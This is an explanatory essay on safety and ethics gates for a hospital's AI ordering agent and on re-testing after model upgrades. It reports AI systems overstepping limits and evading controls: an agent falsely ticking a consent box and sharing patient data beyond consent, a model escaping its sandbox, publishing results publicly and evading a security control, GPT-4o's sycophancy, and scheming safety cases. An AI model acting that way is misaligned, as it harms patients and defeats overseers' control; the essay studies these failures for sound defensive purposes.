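In one of these cases, an agent obtained a patient's consent and still violated it. The patient, who wanted a mobility scooter, allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed when the authorisation would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him about this. It then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office. A check that only looked for a signed form would have allowed the booking,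 so the check also has to compare what the patient agreed to with what the agent is about to do.

In 76% of runs, the agent read a guide explaining when to obtain consent. Permission failures still occurred in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which the agent hadn't read it. The agents chose whether to read the guide, so the difference may not be due to it.

Agents may also follow a rule at first and break it later. *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derived 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes for mental health care, then tested nine models on 1,058 scenarios in which a simulated user keeps pressing for something improper, for example by claiming urgency or saying the model is the only one they trust. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 violated a principle in its first reply in 13.0% of scenarios, and within 15 replies in 52.0%. For the newer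 GPT-5.5, the figures were 7.5% and 31.0%.

These rates don't predict ordinary use, because a search program chose the tactics most likely to succeed. The same model, Qwen3-32B, also played the user and judged the replies, so its mistakes may have affected the results. Even so, the increase is large enough that a hospital shouldn't rely on a test of only the agent's first replies if patients or relatives can argue with it.

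Many ethics checks use a model as the judge, as the hospital's gate does when it interprets a nurse's note. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that such judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the 10 studies that reported it.

A judging model's average agreement with humans can hide poor agreement on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judging models with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. A hospital that uses one model to check consent, honesty and authority therefore needs to measure the model's agreement with humans separately for each.

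A panel of models can judge answers better than a single model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, asked ten freely downloadable models 800 questions on medical ethics and had the other nine score each model's answers. On 100 answers that three people also scored, a single judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human average, compared with 0.76 for the panel's. The people's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with one another, so the panel came close to the best result one could expect.

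Jin and colleagues trained a judge instead. Six experts labelled answers from 12 models. In a separate test, the judge matched labels produced by another model 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. However, both models came from the Qwen family, so they may share mistakes, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### A veto or a weighted score

The gate has to combine the safety and ethics results. The gate can require an order to pass both checks, or it can score the order on each check and allow the order if the weighted total is high enough.

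Weighing can cause one kind of success to cancel out another kind of failure. Suppose safety counts for 70% of the total and ethics for 30%, and an order needs 0.70 to go ahead. The sleeping tablet that the patient refused scores 0.98 for safety and 0.10 for ethics. Its total is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.716,

so the gate allows it. (The weights and scores are illustrative.) With a veto, the refusal would have stopped the order.

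The same problem can affect the decision to release a version. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework that starts with a register of everything an agent can do and the risks involved. Developers turn the register into rules that allow or deny each action, and send the riskiest actions to a person. Before release, they run the agent through 50 to 100 test scenarios and measure, among other things, whether its actions affect some groups disproportionately. They combine the results into a single Risk Coverage Score, which they can weight by the severity and likelihood of each risk. An agent that blocks nearly every malicious instruction could earn a high score while treating one group of patients worse, so the hospital should set a minimum for each result before looking at the total. Khan and colleagues describe how to validate the framework but report no results, and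 they leave integrating explicit ethical decision-making to future work.

Jin and colleagues apply a veto first. An answer gets a score of −1 if it breaks a law or ethical rule or encourages something unsafe, however good the rest of it is. They score only the remaining answers on qualities such as empathy and practical advice. This seems sensible for hospitals too, since kindness shouldn't make up for an illegal suggestion.

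Emergencies are hard for both methods. Suppose a woman arrives unconscious with a severe allergic reaction and may die within minutes without adrenaline. A gate with a strict veto blocks the order for adrenaline because her record contains no consent. A gate that weighs the results will probably allow it because the benefit is so great. Now suppose an unconscious man is bleeding heavily and carries a signed card refusing blood transfusions. A gate that weighs the results may allow a transfusion for the same reason, even though he refused it in advance for just this situation.

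It is better to keep the veto and write the exception into the consent standard. Staff may then treat a patient without consent if the patient can't be asked, delay would be dangerous and there is no known refusal. Doctors commonly follow a similar rule. Under this standard, the adrenaline passes the consent check and the transfusion fails it.

A veto still depends on how well the people who wrote it foresaw the exceptions, so missing consent in an emergency should trigger immediate escalation rather than a block. At the hospital, a doctor has to sign the adrenaline order anyway, because it isn't a repeat order. Staff must also be able to give the drug without waiting for the agent or its gate.

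### Can an ethical judgement be pass or fail?

One objection to ethics checks is that no list of rules and exceptions can replace ethical judgement. Two good doctors may reach different decisions from the same facts, and a pass mark would turn one doctor's view into a rule for everyone.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) provides strong evidence for this. In the study, 25 physicians, recruited mainly through American academic hospitals, were given 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.244 on a version of the measure for larger groups. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

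The 12 models tested were far more consistent. When asked about each case ten times, 11 of them gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to the four principles. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. Patients in a hospital with 25 doctors can seek a second opinion, but if one of these models judged every order, the same priorities would apply to every patient.

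Defenders of gates can reply that a gate only has to stop clear violations, let clearly acceptable actions through and pass doubtful cases to a person, so it doesn't have to resolve dilemmas itself. Chandak and colleagues chose their cases because they were hard, and their reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidates. Most of the hospital's 300 daily orders are nothing like the cases they chose. Judges can also be very good at recognising clear failures. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressured models acting as emergency doctors, and a panel of three judging models agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians about when a model had given in (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94).

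This is a good reply, but it assumes that the gate can recognise a doubtful case. The *SycoEval-EM* panel did badly at this. The clinicians labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, a category separate from giving in and refusing, but the panel never used that label. Chandak and colleagues found that models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians (average correlation −0.005). A model may therefore give the same answer ten times on a case that splits doctors evenly.

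The hospital should list the facts that make a case doubtful, such as a dispute between relatives or uncertainty about whether the patient can make the decision. The gate then sends any order involving one of these facts to a person, however confident the judging model is.

Some ethical requirements are also hard to check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's permissions as the evidence for them changes. Shajari concedes that many social and ethical requirements cannot be reliably observed or enforced, and that writing them into a system's rules does not guarantee that they protect anyone. Shajari tested the method only on a simulated trading system and does not claim that it prevents ethical harms.

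Software can confirm that a patient said yes when asked for consent, but not that she understood the question or felt free to refuse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends telling patients in plain language that a computer system has analysed their data and that they can ask for a human review. It warns that a long technical form can be disclosure in name only, yet such a form would pass a check for a signature. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of their automatic grading because applying them required judgement about the conversation. People therefore still need to talk to patients and read a sample of the agent's conversations.

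### When an upgrade affects ethics but not safety

Suppose the hospital's agent also explains new drugs to patients on a bedside screen and records whether they agree. After an upgrade, the share of patients who refuse falls from 8% to 2% (illustrative figures). The doses are as safe as before, so the safety results don't change. The consent check also passes, since it finds a record of agreement.

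The new version of the model may explain the drugs better, or it may be so persuasive that patients agree to things they don't want. The hospital can find out which by interviewing some patients, but only if it notices that their refusal rate has changed. An upgrade can also make a model too eager to agree with users, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

Changes outside the model can have similar effects. Yang and colleagues tested their ten models on 400 clinical dilemmas, with and without a short instruction to put avoiding harm first. The instruction lowered the autonomy scores of eight models. For one of them, OLMo-2-32B, the score for avoiding harm hardly changed, from 1.82 to 1.79 out of 2, but the autonomy score fell from 1.70 to 1.55 and the justice score from 1.46 to 1.26. A hospital that added such an instruction and repeated only its safety tests would miss these declines.

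The computing budget also affects how well an agent follows rules. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced how much Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 could reason, the share of runs that achieved all the outcomes fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, while the share that did so without breaking a rule fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. This was a cut in reasoning and not an upgrade, but it shows that rule-following can change much more than task success.

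An upgrade can also shift errors onto one group without adding any. Here is an illustrative example with 10,000 orders.

| Patients | Orders | Wrong orders, old version | Wrong orders, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 9,000 | 90 (1.0%) | 72 (0.8%) |
| Interpreter needed | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 100 (1.0%) |

Both versions pass a safety check that limits the overall error rate to 1%, but patients who need an interpreter now receive almost three times as many wrong orders as before.

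There is evidence of such shifts in clinical prediction models, which are simpler than agents. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeated retraining changed predictions more for some social groups than for others, a difference that overall measures can miss. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that changing a model's prompt raised accuracy but could make the predictions less fair. Adding summaries of people's case notes could improve fairness on average but widen the largest gaps between groups.

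Detecting a shift takes a lot of data. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) reports 2,000 trial audits, each comparing an updated model with its original on the same cases. Each audit used 1,250 observations per reporting period to test whether the update had changed the gap between groups in how often the model caught true cases, with a margin of half a percentage point. One statistical method reached a correct conclusion in 78 audits and a wrong one in 3. A second method, which reached conclusions more often, was right in 376 and wrong in 43, and in 13 of those 43 it wrongly concluded that the gap had narrowed. Even the second method was right in fewer than one in five audits, so if the hospital's audit finds no clear change in fairness, the most likely reason may be that it had too few cases to detect one.

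## Why a passed check may not hold after an upgrade

The hospital's new version has passed all 500 cases in the regression set, and the pharmacists would like it to keep placing repeat orders for the 40 drugs. Those results are direct evidence about the new version, but the permission also rested on other work, all of it done with the old version. Before granting permission, the hospital ran the old version on 3,000 realistic test orders, and no order that could have killed a patient got past the gate. Staff also measured how many wrong orders the gate missed, and they chose many of the 500 cases because the old version had once got them wrong. These figures are illustrative.

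The case for re-testing has four premises:

1. A pass is evidence about one version of the system under the conditions of the test.
2. Carrying that pass over to a new version assumes that nothing relevant has changed.
3. A capability upgrade gives a reason to doubt that assumption.
4. In a high-stakes domain, wrongly carrying a pass over usually costs more than re-testing.

If these are true, the hospital should re-test the new version before letting it keep the old one's permissions.

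### What a test result is about

Researchers in educational measurement met a similar problem long before AI. An exam may show that a pupil can do the algebra on the syllabus, and a university may then use the mark to predict whether the pupil will cope with an engineering degree. The measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that validity belongs to each use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. In his argument-based approach, people defend a use by setting out the inferences from the score to the decision and giving evidence for each one. Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for a weak inference elsewhere.

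*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this approach to AI and describes each result with five fields. Here are the fields for the hospital, where staff also plan to let the new version prepare a week of orders at a time.

| Field | Tests behind the permission | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Old model with the old tools | New model with a tool that reads outside prescriptions |
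| Population | Repeat orders for the 40 drugs | The same |
| Conditions | One order per task | Up to a week of orders per task |
| Outcome | Whether a potentially lethal order gets past the gate | The same |
| Period | March to May | From September |

Where a field differs between the tested system and the one in use, somebody needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. A shared model name isn't enough, because the hospital's system includes a prompt, tools and a gate as well as the model the developer tested.

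Even a careful safety document can leave unclear which system it covers. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises how explicit the argument is, but the six reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. Without a clear definition, nobody can tell which later changes would produce a system that the argument doesn't cover.

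An action gate checks every order afresh, but the hospital's reason for trusting the gate still depends on old tests. Staff believe that it misses 10% of wrong orders because they counted its misses on mistakes made by the old version of the agent. The new version may make different mistakes, so the 10% figure may no longer hold.

The reply does hold when the gate limits an agent to options that are all acceptable. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes such a case for AI systems that analyse studies and may report an effect that doesn't exist. If a rule keeps the rate of these errors within its limit whichever allowed analysis the AI chooses, a new model or an edited prompt requires no new validation, but a new input or a new rule for excluding data does. The hospital has a few tasks like this. If the agent only chooses at which of three approved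 times a nurse should give a vitamin tablet, a stronger model can't make the outcome worse. Choosing doses is different, because no rule guarantees that every order the gate allows is right for the patient.

### From the old version to the new one

Reynolds calls the step from observed cases to unobserved ones a projection. Projectibility is whether a projection is warranted, given the new cases and the intended use.

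The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been "grue", which means green if first examined before some future date and blue if first examined after it. Both descriptions fit all the observations, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. The hospital's 3,000 orders likewise fit both "this agent gets no lethal orders past the gate" and "this agent gets no lethal orders past the gate while it runs the old model". Another 3,000 tests of the old version would fit both equally well.

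Few people worry that emeralds are grue, because we know of nothing that would change their colour on that date. At the hospital, staff replaced the model that day, which is a reason the system's behaviour might change.

Reynolds illustrates how to record such a situation with an invented law firm that tests an AI research assistant. Lawyers review its memos on 200 requests about termination clauses, and one memo still has a serious defect after review. With 95% confidence, the true rate of such defects is below 2.35%, which is within the firm's limit of 3%, so the firm counts its claim as supported. For a later model, the same claim is unresolved. It would be "defeated" only if the firm had evidence that the later model exceeds the limit, and the firm has none. The new version's permission at the hospital is unresolved in the same sense.

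This doesn't make the old tests invalid. Shajari separates evidence that is still valid from evidence that still applies. A piece of evidence may support an agent's authority only if

Valid(evidence, now) **and** Applicable(evidence, current state).

A test result stops applying when the system or its surroundings no longer meet the conditions the test assumed. This is different from the result being invalid, as it would be if the answers had been marked wrongly. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passes its tests under ordinary market conditions, and then a severe disruption hits the market. The tests were sound and the agent hasn't changed, but the results no longer justify letting it trade on its own.

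This distinction gives the hospital a reason to keep its old results rather than discard them as invalid. They apply again once staff restore the old model, tools and working conditions, and without them the hospital would have nothing to support a return to the old version.

Some evidence also remains valid after a change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register of the components on which each piece of evidence depends, such as the model, prompts, tools and memory. When a component changes, staff can look up whether they need only record the change, have a person review the evidence, or run the test again. Tests showing that the hospital's dose rule does its arithmetic correctly don't depend on the model, so they remain fully valid when the model changes. The gate's miss rate depends on the mistakes the agent makes, so staff need to measure it again for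 a new model.

#### Can the hospital rely on the developer's tests?

The developer has tested the new model too, probably on far more cases than the hospital could manage. The hospital can reasonably use those results for general properties, such as how well the model resists malicious instructions, but it first has to confirm that the developer tested the version the hospital received. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out criteria for this, including whether users can match the model they call to a published safety evaluation and whether the provider systematically repeats its evaluations after updates. A name like "latest" doesn't identify a version, because the provider can reassign it to a different model.

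But the developer hasn't seen the hospital's patients, prompt or pharmacists. Reynolds argues that only the organisation using a system can sample its own cases and observe its own reviewers. The hospital also can't simply combine the developer's results with its own older ones. In another of Reynolds's invented cases, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a tool that has to find the texts itself. Both figures are accurate, but if the tool misses a decisive court case in 20% of its searches and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

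Real products have had a similar problem. A preregistered evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to legal research tools, which vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. The developer's tests can therefore reduce the hospital's work, but the hospital still has to test the whole system on its own orders.

### What an upgrade changes

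A capability upgrade deserves more suspicion than most changes because its purpose is to alter what the agent can do. It can affect the agent's behavior even when staff change nothing else. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, warns that replacing the model while keeping the same prompts "feels safe", although different models interpret the same instructions differently. If the hospital's prompt mentions "the usual dose", the old version may have interpreted this as the patient's previous dose, and the new one as the standard adult dose.

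An upgrade can also let the agent complete sequences of steps that the old version never managed. Suppose the agent queries the patient database to look things up, and its account also has permission to change records. Nobody worried about that permission because the old version never wrote a working query that changed a record, but the new version can. When it notices an implausible weight in a record, it may correct the figure itself instead of asking a nurse, and the next dose check will use the new figure. The gate intercepts only orders, so nothing checks the change to the record.

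People also give a more capable agent longer tasks, so the new version can fail more often per task even if it is as reliable as the old one at every step. Suppose, again for illustration, that each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake. A 5-step task then goes wrong 0.5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005), and a 50-step task goes wrong 4.9% of the time, about ten times as often. In practice, the steps probably won't be independent, because the agent will base Thursday's dose partly on what it decided on Monday.

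### When safety depended on the agent being unable to do something

The hospital ignored the database account because of an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of AI systems, illustrates this with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Only inability disappears simply because the robber becomes more capable.

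In a proper inability argument, testers list the ways a system could cause unacceptable harm and design safer stand-in tasks that it would have to be able to do first. They then train the system on these tasks and show that it still fails. The training is needed because systems don't always reveal what they can do without it, and advanced ones might deliberately hide it. Finally, testers have to argue that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it. An upgrade is one such modification, so testers have to make the argument again or replace it.

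Testers can allow for modest changes by measuring a margin of safety. The hospital's old version had a wide margin if it could not even write a query to read a record, and a small one if it could read records but not change them. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong evidence but says they scale poorly, because systems able to do much of the world's office work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly expects developers to start with inability arguments and to need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous thresholds.

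Developers may be working to remove the inability their safety argument depends on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this its "fundamental concern" about Google DeepMind's case. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could help it scheme, but it also makes a product more useful. The reviewers therefore want such a case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. The hospital, for example, could have written down that its reason for ignoring the database account would no longer hold once any version produced a working query that changed a record.

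A control is more durable. If the hospital removes the account's permission to change records, the next model can't use that permission, however capable it is. But a control still depends on certain things staying the same. The sample control argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a promise not to modify the system in a way that lets it use its harmful abilities. Connecting a second tool that can edit records would break that promise.

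### Fewer mistakes, but harder ones to catch

An upgrade can make the agent better and still leave patients worse off. Across the whole building, the gate let through 1 of the old version's 10 wrong orders a day. Suppose the new version proposes only 5. It no longer makes crude mistakes, such as putting a decimal point in the wrong place. Its remaining mistakes are plausible doses based on a misread note, and the gate misses 40% of these. (All the figures are illustrative.)

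| Per day | Old version | What staff expect from the new version | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders proposed | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Share the gate misses | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong orders let through | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong orders stopped | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Good orders stopped | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 |

Staff who assume the gate's miss rate is unchanged will expect the upgrade to halve the number of wrong orders that get through, but that number doubles. One wrong order a day got through before the upgrade. With 5 wrong orders a day now, the upgrade helps only if the gate misses fewer than 20% of them.

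Staff would struggle to notice this from the gate's log, which would show 3 wrong orders stopped each day instead of 9, just as it would if the agent had improved. The pharmacist would review about 23 stopped orders a day, 20 of them fine, and so would have even more reason to approve by habit. To find the higher miss rate, staff would have to check a sample of the orders the gate allowed.

The calculation has the general form

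*P*(wrong and let through) = *P*(wrong, for this version) × *P*(missed, given a wrong order from this version).

The old tests supply the last term only for the old version. Reynolds illustrates the same problem with several legal AI systems that, like the hospital's figures, are invented. Their reviewers catch 90% of defects on average. The weaker systems mostly make up citations, which any reviewer notices, while the stronger ones mostly leave out a relevant case, which is much harder to spot. The average therefore overstates how well review works for the best systems. The example proves that a better agent behind an unchanged gate can produce worse results, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

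### How much 3,000 clean tests are worth

Very rare failures are a separate problem, because even a long series of tests may contain none. Suppose every order has the same unknown probability *p* of being lethal and getting past the gate, and the test orders are independent. The chance of seeing no such failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For any higher value, a clean result would have been even less likely. To find the bound, we solve

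(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 orders a day, that bound still allows an average of one lethal order a day. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equation with a higher confidence level, 99%, which raises the number of clean tests needed for the same bound to about 4,600.

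The rule also requires independent test cases that resemble the agent's real work. Running 30 cases a hundred times each doesn't provide 3,000 independent cases, and the regression set contains too many past failures to be representative of that work.

#### Discounting the old tests

After the upgrade, the hospital has to decide how much its 3,000 old tests still count. If staff decide that each is worth a tenth of a test on the new version, the old tests together are worth 300, and the upper bound rises to 3/300, or 1 in 100. More generally, if each old test has weight *w* and the new tests are also clean,

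upper bound ≈ 3 / (*w* × old tests + new tests).

| Weight of each old test | What 3,000 old tests are worth | Upper bound before new tests | New clean tests needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,700 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 3,000 |

This weighting is approximate and guarantees nothing. If the new version is much worse than the old one, even a weight of 0.1 is too high.

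There is a reasonable case for giving a system's old record a weight of 0 after a change. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a record of past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict. They accept that after a change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process that an assessor wants to predict. But they argue that small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant, "but a little less so". They add that it is hard to quantify how much less.

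Old results should count for less because the new version may fail where the old one did not. How much less should depend on how much of the system changed, whether the changed part affects the failure in question, and how well old results predicted new ones after earlier upgrades. Few hospitals will have a long enough record of upgrades to calculate a weight for the old results. One sensible pharmacist might choose 0.5 and another 0.1, and the old data can't show which is right. They should therefore agree on a weight before seeing the new results, and check whether a lower one would change the decision.

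Some earlier findings can also deserve more weight than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a paper on keeping research papers up to date, treats accuracy and pass rates as highly sensitive to a major new model, while some findings about people or institutions should outlast a model generation. The hospital might similarly give little weight to its agent's measured error rate but still trust its own finding that reviewers miss more at the end of a night shift.

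### If the new model is probably better

New models usually make fewer mistakes than old ones, so a heavy discount can seem unreasonable. Salako and colleagues list several good reasons to expect a replacement to be no worse, such as better development methods, fixes for known faults or an added safety monitor, but each leaves some doubt. Better methods generally produce better systems but can occasionally produce a bad one, and fixes sometimes introduce new faults.

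Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much such a belief is worth. Suppose we know that the old system fails once in 1,000 uses, and we are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. This tells us nothing about how bad the new system would be if we were wrong, so the most cautious assumption is that it would always fail. The worst-case expected failure rate is then about

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

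or 1 in 10. Nobody would seriously predict this, but it takes some testing to rule it out. In a similar case, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst-case figure before testing is 11%. Ten clean tests of the new system reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.1%.

Confidence in a new model is a good reason to shorten the re-test, but not to skip it. Even a few passed tests can make it much less likely that the upgrade is disastrous, but they provide little evidence about failures as rare as a lethal order.

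Even if an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, they can be too optimistic if they start from what the old system's record shows about its failure rate and update this with failure-free tests of the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove this, and the reason is that "no worse" is compatible with the new system being only as good as the old one wherever the old one was already very reliable. In one of their examples, after 100,000 failure-free tests, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while a cautious calculation from the same starting figures gives 2.6 in 100,000.

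A better component can also make the whole system less reliable, for instance when its specification wrongly describes what the system needs from it. The hospital's prompt may contain an outdated dosing instruction that the old model usually ignored. A new model that follows instructions more faithfully would then make more mistakes.

### The cost of waiting

The hospital can weigh the harm of delaying a better version against the risk of a bad upgrade, using the earlier illustrative figures. Suppose a re-test takes 14 days. If the gate still misses only 10% of wrong orders, switching immediately would reduce the number let through from 1 a day to 0.5, so waiting costs 7 wrong orders. If the gate misses 40%, switching immediately lets through 1 extra wrong order a day until someone notices. If that takes 90 days, re-testing prevents 90 wrong orders. Let *q* be the probability that the gate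 has become this much worse at catching the agent's mistakes. Re-testing then lets fewer wrong orders through on average if

*q* × 90 > (1 − *q*) × 7,

which means *q* > 7/97, or about 7%.

This assumes the re-test detects every bad upgrade. In simulated tests by Qin and colleagues, screening caught 18 of 24 deliberately faulty skill modules and accepted all 18 sound ones. The faults included expanded permissions and weaker error recovery. If the hospital's re-test also caught three-quarters of bad upgrades, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

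How quickly staff notice a problem matters more. If they would notice the extra errors within 14 days, the threshold in the original calculation would be 33%, and close monitoring might look like a reasonable substitute for re-testing. But monitoring detects a wrong order only after it has got through, and Reynolds objects that learning about a high-stakes system this way only shifts the burden of uncertainty elsewhere, in this case to patients. The calculation also counts a late vitamin tablet and a fatal overdose as one wrong order each. If the errors the gate misses are especially dangerous, re-testing is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

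For some upgrades, the harm from waiting should decide whether to switch before the re-test is finished. Reynolds accepts lighter evidence for a low-consequence drafting aid than for a system whose output goes into court filings without independent verification. Even in a high-stakes domain such as medicine, a fault in the old version may already be injuring patients, and keeping that version for another 14 days could be more dangerous than any likely fault in its replacement. The hospital could then switch at once and have a pharmacist sign every order until staff finish the re-test, although this would slow treatment.

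## Cases in which a changed system failed after passing

Companies have several times changed an AI system, tested it, and discovered a fault only once the system was in use. Their accounts can help a hospital decide what sort of re-test it needs. Repeating its existing tests can protect the hospital from faults those tests would catch in the changed system, but someone has to write new tests for the faults they would miss.

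### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's tests.

The new version generally did well on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

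Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while, and no release test measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

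OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings, so it probably had the same weakness as the training, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test.

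OpenAI had already run its old checks on this version, so repeating them would not have helped. It needed a test for sycophancy, which it said it was adding to its release process. It also needed a rule for concerns that testers could not quantify, and it now commits to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B results look good. The hospital could face the same conflict if patients rated the new bedside explanations highly but a nurse felt that the agent was talking people into things.

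### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave it limited, monitored use inside the company, where it behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it got out of its isolated test environment and published its results on a public site, although its instructions were to share them only within the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security control that had blocked it. The old arrangement had been safe partly because models stopped when blocked, so the inability argument no longer held for the new model.

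Steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never have approved, so approving or blocking each action separately was not enough. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and let users see more of what the model was doing. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new one to retain them.

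Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

OpenAI gives no figure for how many actions the safeguards caught, and a replayed run did not always match the original. The replays came from incidents staff already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

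The old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, so rerunning them would have achieved little. OpenAI needed tests that lasted as long as the model's real tasks, and it learned what to include in them by watching the model misbehave. This was tolerable because the model's use was limited and staff were monitoring it. A hospital that wants its agent to prepare a week of orders at a time should write week-long tests first, because otherwise it will discover the agent's failures while treating patients.

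### Three small changes to a harness

Changes to the harness, the software around a model, can also cause failures. In March and April 2026, three changes to the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made the product worse.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" because some users were waiting a very long time for answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter delays. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while making caching more efficient, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it instructed the agent to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this instruction lowered the quality of the code, and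 Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) summarises three reasons: Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a prompt change.

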